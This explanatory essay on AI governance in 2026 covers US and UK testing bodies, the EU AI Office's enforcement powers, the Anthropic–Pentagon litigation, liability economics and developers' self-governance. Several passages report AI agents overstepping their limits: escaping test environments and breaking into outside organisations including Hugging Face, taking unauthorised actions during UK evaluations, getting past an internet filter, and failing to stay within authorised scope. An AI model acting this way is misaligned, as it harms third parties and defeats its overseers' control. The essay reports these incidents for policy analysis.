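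CAISI has had an especially unsettled year. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, became acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. After Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

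In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has softened its findings.

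The center was never independent, so *Slaughter* did not cause these problems. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would write the center into law and authorise its funding. More money would help, because the center's whole budget is half of what the earlier example assumed one developer would spend on complying with a safety law.

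The UK institute is better funded, and it publishes uncomfortable results. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on 19 occasions across ten evaluation runs. But it cannot make a developer submit a model or fix one. It depends on developers' goodwill, and a harsh report might lead a developer to deny it early access to the next model. However, developers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them.

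### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can require a developer to hand over documents and other information needed to judge its compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model, with help from outside experts and access to source code. Article 93 lets them require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model or remove it from the market. A developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

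The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, gives developers the right to see the case file and reply to preliminary findings before the Commission fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic had no such right when it received the commerce secretary's letter in June.

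The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) One set covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

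The AI Office then faced a harder case, in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents during the summer, and both voluntarily gave the office documents. Officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such losses of control.

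The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that an accident during a test is outside the law. A Commission official answered that the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The lawyers' reading is simpler for an unreleased model, since escaping from a test is not the same as going on sale. Their case is weaker for a model already available in Europe, because its developer had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks before the incident.

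In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The office had not announced a fine or restricted a model in its first four months.

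That is a normal pace for the Commission. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If an AI case takes as long and time horizons double every four months, they will have grown 64-fold by the time the case ends. Restricting a model could have an effect sooner than a fine, but officials have yet to show how quickly they can use that power.

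The office also has few people for the work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that just over 40 of its more than 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit before the powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office is also not independent in the way the FTC used to be. It is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A commissioner might therefore delay a justified case to protect a trade deal, or pursue a weak case to gain leverage.

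### Testing and enforcement in different hands

The EU's AI Office can both evaluate models and act on what it finds. No other body covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which leaves out the United States and China, can do both. Only four of the paper's nine dedicated AI regulators have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two regulators in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

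Most countries have instead given AI duties to bodies they already had, such as ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities. Of the 144 bodies in the study, 113 existed before anyone gave them work on AI. This has advantages. For example, a central bank can write to the banks it supervises about AI and expect them to listen, without waiting for a new law. But it has no authority over the companies that train the models those banks use. Of the 97 provisions the study found in sector-specific rules, only four concerned evaluating a model itself, and no regulator could enforce any of the four.

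Separating testing from enforcement can work. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make safety rules. It can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration freely because the board did not certify the aircraft, and the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. By contrast, if the UK institute finds that a model is dangerous, no law requires a minister to respond or the developer to delay the release.

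## What can courts do, and what comes too late for them?

An official or company that disobeys a court order can be punished for contempt, whereas a minister may ignore a testing body's warning. Courts can check public bodies through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a body acted lawfully and can undo what it did. They can also hold a developer liable and make it pay for harm it caused.

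### How a contract dispute became a security label

In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the department already contained the two limits the two sides later fought over, on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its Claude models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

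That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might treat its models as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply them.

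Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, so a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts.

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

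Hegseth relied on a 2010 law about the military's national security systems and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey explains on the legal site Lawfare that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 9 March Anthropic therefore filed one case there and another in a federal trial court in San Francisco. In both, it argued that the Pentagon had misread the law, skipped required steps, punished it for its speech and given it no chance to respond.

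### Two courts and two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

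Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on every main point:

| Issue | Judge Lin (2010 law) | D.C. Circuit majority (2018 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk? | No. The Pentagon had no basis for suspecting covert sabotage | Yes. Training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive |
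| Did Hegseth properly rule out milder measures? | No. The record contains only boilerplate | Yes. He could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No. It acted because of the contract dispute |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes. Nobody had shown any urgency | No. A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The courts could disagree about the definition because the statutes are worded differently. The 2010 law covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the 2010 law and accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But he held that the 2018 Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",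 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Her reading is more convincing than Katsas's, because under his almost any software supplier could be a supply chain risk. National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off a customer who has not paid.

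The courts also disagreed about speech, which differences in wording cannot explain. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin pointed to Michael's assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove it would have imposed the same penalty anyway.

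Lin has the stronger argument about Hegseth's announcement on X. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would change suppliers, but not why it would forbid companies that sell it boots to deal with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed such a ban. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower designation, limited to Pentagon work, which a contract dispute more plausibly explains.

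Lin also found that Anthropic had not proved one of its claims, that Trump had no power to tell every agency to drop a supplier. She blocked agencies from carrying out his directive because it was retaliatory, so a president with a lawful motive might still be able to give the same instruction.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do so.

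On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes its ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, while civilian agencies can use it. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

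### How far should judges trust the Pentagon?

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, because officials have secret intelligence and military experience that courts lack. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in Lin's court that every other frontier model is one too, so that opacity cannot justify singling out one developer.

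Courts have more reason to defer to the executive on a prediction about an enemy than on the meaning of a statute, which judges have had to decide for themselves since *Loper Bright*. They have even less reason to defer on procedure, which Lin could check without military expertise. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, wrote it instead.

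Proving procedural mistakes may not gain a company much, though. In other cases the D.C. Circuit has sent a flawed designation back to the government without cancelling it, as it did in 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. In Anthropic's case the majority called the Pentagon's procedural failures harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to Anthropic's petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If the petition describes the ruling fairly, an official who decides before seeing the evidence is less likely to lose a procedural challenge than one whom the evidence might have persuaded.

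### When an order ends before a judge can rule

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued over the June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To bring a case in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could fix. Legion could point to its developers, who had lost access to the models. The government could reply that Anthropic itself had switched the models off, but Anthropic did so because of the order.

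A citizen who thought the government had lifted the order too soon would probably have no standing to sue, because everyone else shares her fear of a dangerous model. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. Courts are therefore much better at stopping excessive regulation than at correcting weak regulation. If developers persuade an agency to stop enforcing a safety rule, there may be nobody who can sue it.

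Legion also had fewer legal arguments than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that let Lin test whether Hegseth had followed proper steps and given genuine reasons. A company challenging an export control usually has to show that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers.

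Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the order after 18 days. Even if Legion had sued on the first day and its judge had worked as quickly as Lin, a temporary block would have come only one day before the withdrawal.

Federal courts dismiss a case as moot once there is no live dispute left to decide. Officials could otherwise avoid review by withdrawing an order to end a lawsuit and then reissuing it, so a government that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep challenging his past placement on the no-fly list, although the FBI had removed him and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had.

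Legion has a good argument under that precedent, because Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. Withdrawing them did not automatically end the case. Commerce could answer that any new order would rest on new facts about a new jailbreak. Even if Legion won, it would probably get no money for the 18 days, because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims unless Congress has allowed them. A ruling would mainly help the next developer or customer.

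### Paying afterwards or obeying beforehand

Courts use judicial review to control those who govern AI, but they rely mostly on liability to control developers directly. In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained when liability works by comparing it with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

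Liability usually makes better use of developers' knowledge than regulation does, and costs less to run. A developer generally understands its own model better than an official does, so it can find the cheapest way to prevent harm if it knows it will have to pay for that harm. Courts also spend little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator inspects careful and careless companies alike. The point about knowledge is weaker for frontier AI than for a factory machine, because developers regularly discover new abilities in their models after training, and intelligence agencies may know more than developers do about who would misuse those models.

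Regulation works better than lawsuits when a company could not pay the damages or might never be sued. Suppose a hacker uses a model to write malicious code and steals a hospital's records. The hospital may never learn which model the hacker used, and if it does, the developer can blame the hacker.

The EU has made some of these cases easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A judge can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it might help a patient but not the hospital.

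Shavell concluded that society usually needs both liability and regulation. For frontier AI, liability is well suited to frequent, limited harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice to a customer. It is much weaker against a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

### A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 billion

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss is $500 million a year. But a developer with $50 billion to lose cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay the other $450 billion but cannot collect it.

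Now suppose better security would halve the risk and cost $100 million a year. It would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, so it is well worth buying. But the developer would save only $25 million in expected liability, and would refuse if it cared only about money. A regulator could require the security.

Even the largest developers could have this problem. Anthropic's valuation has reportedly passed $900 billion, but that figure mostly reflects hopes of future sales, and much of it would probably vanish the day one of the company's models caused a catastrophe. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would have even less to lose.

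One proposed solution is compulsory insurance. Insuring the full $500 billion would cost at least $500 million a year, so the developer would pay for the whole risk in advance. The developer would also have a reason to buy the $100 million security if the insurer cut the premium by $250 million in return.

Insurers would struggle to set that premium because they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. They also make money by spreading independent risks, but a single flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. The example also needs roughly thirty times the coverage available for a serious American nuclear accident. Nuclear plants have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after such an accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The law caps the nuclear industry's liability at about that amount.

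The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the example, the developer ignores $450 million of expected harm a year. If such an accident happened once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $4.5 billion each time would cover that harm, and the developer could afford to pay them.

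The court would first have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the two sides' experts might easily differ by a factor of a hundred. American states also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could change that, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the accident did $10 million in damage, Weil's award would be 450 times the compensation. Nobody could sue over a near miss that hurt no one, and the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself.

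### What two years of litigation can buy

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that copyright law permitted training on the books as fair use, but not storing pirated copies. Anthropic settled, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the $1.5 billion settlement is the largest ever in an American copyright class action and covers about 482,000 books by 370,000 authors. The authors get about $3,000 per book, and their lawyers get more than $101 million, nearly 7% of the total.

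This was a fairly easy case for a court. The pirated books could be counted, copyright law sets minimum damages for each one, and the two sides settled before trial. The case still took about two years, during which Anthropic released several generations of models. The payment was also only 0.3% of the $500 billion in harm from the earlier example, and although money can compensate an author for a copied book, it cannot undo a successful attack on a power grid.

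Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is at a much earlier stage. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave minors harmful content about eating disorders, self-harm and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. In July it moved the case from state to federal court, arguing that Florida's claims rely partly on a federal children's privacy law. OpenAI's response was due on 24 August, but Uthmeier could contest the move and Judge Aileen Cannon could send the case back. The parties may spend months arguing over which court should hear the case before anyone decides whether ChatGPT was unsafe.

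### Who comes out ahead

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974) that courts can favour the rich even when no judge is biased. He distinguished one-shotters, who go to court once, from repeat players, who go regularly. An injured user is usually a one-shotter facing a developer that is a repeat player, with permanent lawyers and experience from earlier cases. The developer also writes the terms of service, which may send disputes to private arbitration, where no judge publishes a ruling.

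A repeat player can also settle a case to avoid a precedent that would hurt it in later ones. Imagine that 100 users bring similar claims against a developer for $5 million each, and that the first to reach an appeals court has an even chance of winning a ruling that decides all of them. Letting that case reach a ruling would cost the developer $250 million on average. It would be better off offering the first user $20 million to settle, and she would be foolish to refuse four times what she asked for. The other 99 users would then lose the chance of a precedent in their favor.

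People who go to court only once can partly overcome this disadvantage by acting together, as the authors did in their class action. A state attorney general is a repeat player too and can insist on a public ruling, although an elected official may prefer a quick settlement to announce before the next election. Anthropic had the money to fight the Pentagon in two courts at once, but a small supplier facing the same threat might have signed the contract without going to court.

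The choice of court also matters. Anthropic won the case it chose to file in San Francisco and lost the one that Congress had assigned to Washington. Trump nominated both judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority, and Biden nominated Lin. But party does not explain everything, because George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson, who dissented.

Settlements have left important questions about AI open. Because Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it, no appeals court ruled in their case on whether training on copyrighted books is fair use, and judges elsewhere need not follow the 2025 decision. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed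 to settle in January 2026. Garcia avoided years of appeals, but the next parent to sue will have to argue again over whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

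## Can the companies govern themselves?

Lawsuits like Garcia's begin after a product has hurt somebody. A developer can hold back a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, without waiting for a new law.

### What developers have and what they lack

Developers combine speed, technical competence and reach better than any other governor. A developer has the training records, the unreleased versions of a model and the staff who built it, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. It can also act in many countries at once, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere within hours of the commerce secretary's letter. A developer can stop a training run just as fast.

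Developers are not always the first to notice problems, though. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Developers lack a mandate from the people who bear the risk. Customers can leave a company they distrust, but leaving protects nobody from a cyberattack that someone else carries out with the company's model. Developers also compete with each other, so delaying a launch for a safety measure loses them sales, while most of the people the measure protects are not their customers. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the line in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

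### The promise to pause

Developers govern themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, requires the company to protect a model better against misuse and theft if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

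If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That promise depended on what Anthropic's models could do, regardless of what its competitors did.

The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous material, to meet its own standard for biological and chemical risks. It activated that standard for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents.

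Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Its announcement explained the new structure at length without mentioning the pause. It gave these reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
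- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged that its strictest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

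Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders must review these reports in some circumstances. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

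According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely still concluded that it had broken its word. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, instead compared such policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves.

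A company's safety policy can be useful as a draft or as a firm commitment, but it cannot be both. Nobody should rely on a draft to hold when competition gets fierce. Ambiguous tests were a good reason to rewrite Anthropic's thresholds, perhaps so that the company would pause whenever it could not rule out a danger. Only the argument about rivals justifies dropping the commitment to pause altogether, and Anthropic already had rivals in 2023.

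A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for them gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. California can penalise a large developer that departs from its own published framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

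### Who can overrule the chief executive?

A company's board can make the company keep a promise that the chief executive would prefer to drop. OpenAI's directors seemed well placed to do this in 2023 because they ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him but gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors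 who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The crisis shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to a popular chief executive when the staff and the main supplier of computing power side with him. It does not show whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because a law firm's review later blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. Directors who could point to a specific danger might have kept more support.

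In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the plan. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

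In 2023, the board had no outside official who could enforce an agreement. But the Foundation is less independent than it sounds, because all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital attacked by someone using Claude could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

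Anthropic's main safeguard against investors is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees wanted to stop a model and he refused, they would have to replace directors and rely on the new board to overrule or dismiss him.

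The trust protects Anthropic from its shareholders better than from its founders. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the company's prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule that would require an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of Dario Amodei. If the trustees tried to remove Dario, they might face the same staff revolt as OpenAI's directors did, from employees whose shares are now worth far more.

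### Pauses without a promise

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, developers began to pause some work anyway. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios reported that part of the pause lasted two weeks. In September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Days later Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

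Developers do not give up a launch in a competitive market without a reason, so these pauses are evidence that they can restrain themselves. But most of the pauses followed incidents, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Thezvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether OpenAI had waited long enough.

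Anthropic's next delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, observes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see when training began. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. But Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and the post accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few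 months apart.

### A race between two firms

A developer might want everyone to slow down but still refuse to slow down much on its own. Suppose, for example, that two firms, A and B, are competing for a $100 billion market, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing.

If both companies slow down, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and they share the market equally, so each can expect 90% of $50 billion, or $45 billion. If both race, the chance rises to 40% and each can expect $30 billion. If only one races, the chance is 30%, but the racer takes $80 billion of the market and leaves its rival $20 billion. The racer can then expect $56 billion and its rival $14 billion.

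| Expected value, in billions | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A $45, B $45 | A $14, B $56 |
| A races | A $56, B $14 | A $30, B $30 |

A does better by racing whether B slows ($56 billion against $45 billion) or races ($30 billion against $14 billion). B faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up $15 billion worse off than if both had slowed, even though neither has misjudged the danger.

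If a lead is worth less, so that a lone racer takes only $60 billion of the market, the racer can expect $42 billion and its rival $28 billion. A would then rather slow if B slows ($45 billion against $42 billion), but would still race if B races ($30 billion against $28 billion). A does better by slowing if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an academic model with a similar case, called "Trust", in which both sides would rather pause but fear that the other will take advantage.

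If a lead is worth less, proof that B has slowed would be enough to persuade A to slow too. In the original example it would not be enough, because A could still gain $11 billion by racing. A penalty for racing of more than $11 billion would make slowing the better choice for A if B slowed, and one of more than $16 billion would make it the better choice whatever B did.

Which version is closer to reality depends on how much a lead is worth. Six weeks may matter little for an ordinary product launch, but could matter far more if a model can help build its successor, because the leader could then pull further ahead. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. A company that believes this is closer to the original example, at least in its research.

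The example also leaves out people who own no part of either firm. They might prefer that neither firm build the model, which would bring the risk to zero but leave the firms with nothing. Even if the firms agreed to slow down and kept their word, they could settle on a 10% risk that voters would find too high.

### What Amodei asked the industry to do

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He wanted enough time for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to check the work, but not a halt.

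His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it down.

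Outside monitoring can still matter if a developer wants to slow down but doubts that its rivals will. By October, six METR employees had offices, company computers and broad access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can redact their findings but not veto them. They cannot see its model architecture, so they may miss some of the advances that a limit on the pace of AI development would have to cover.

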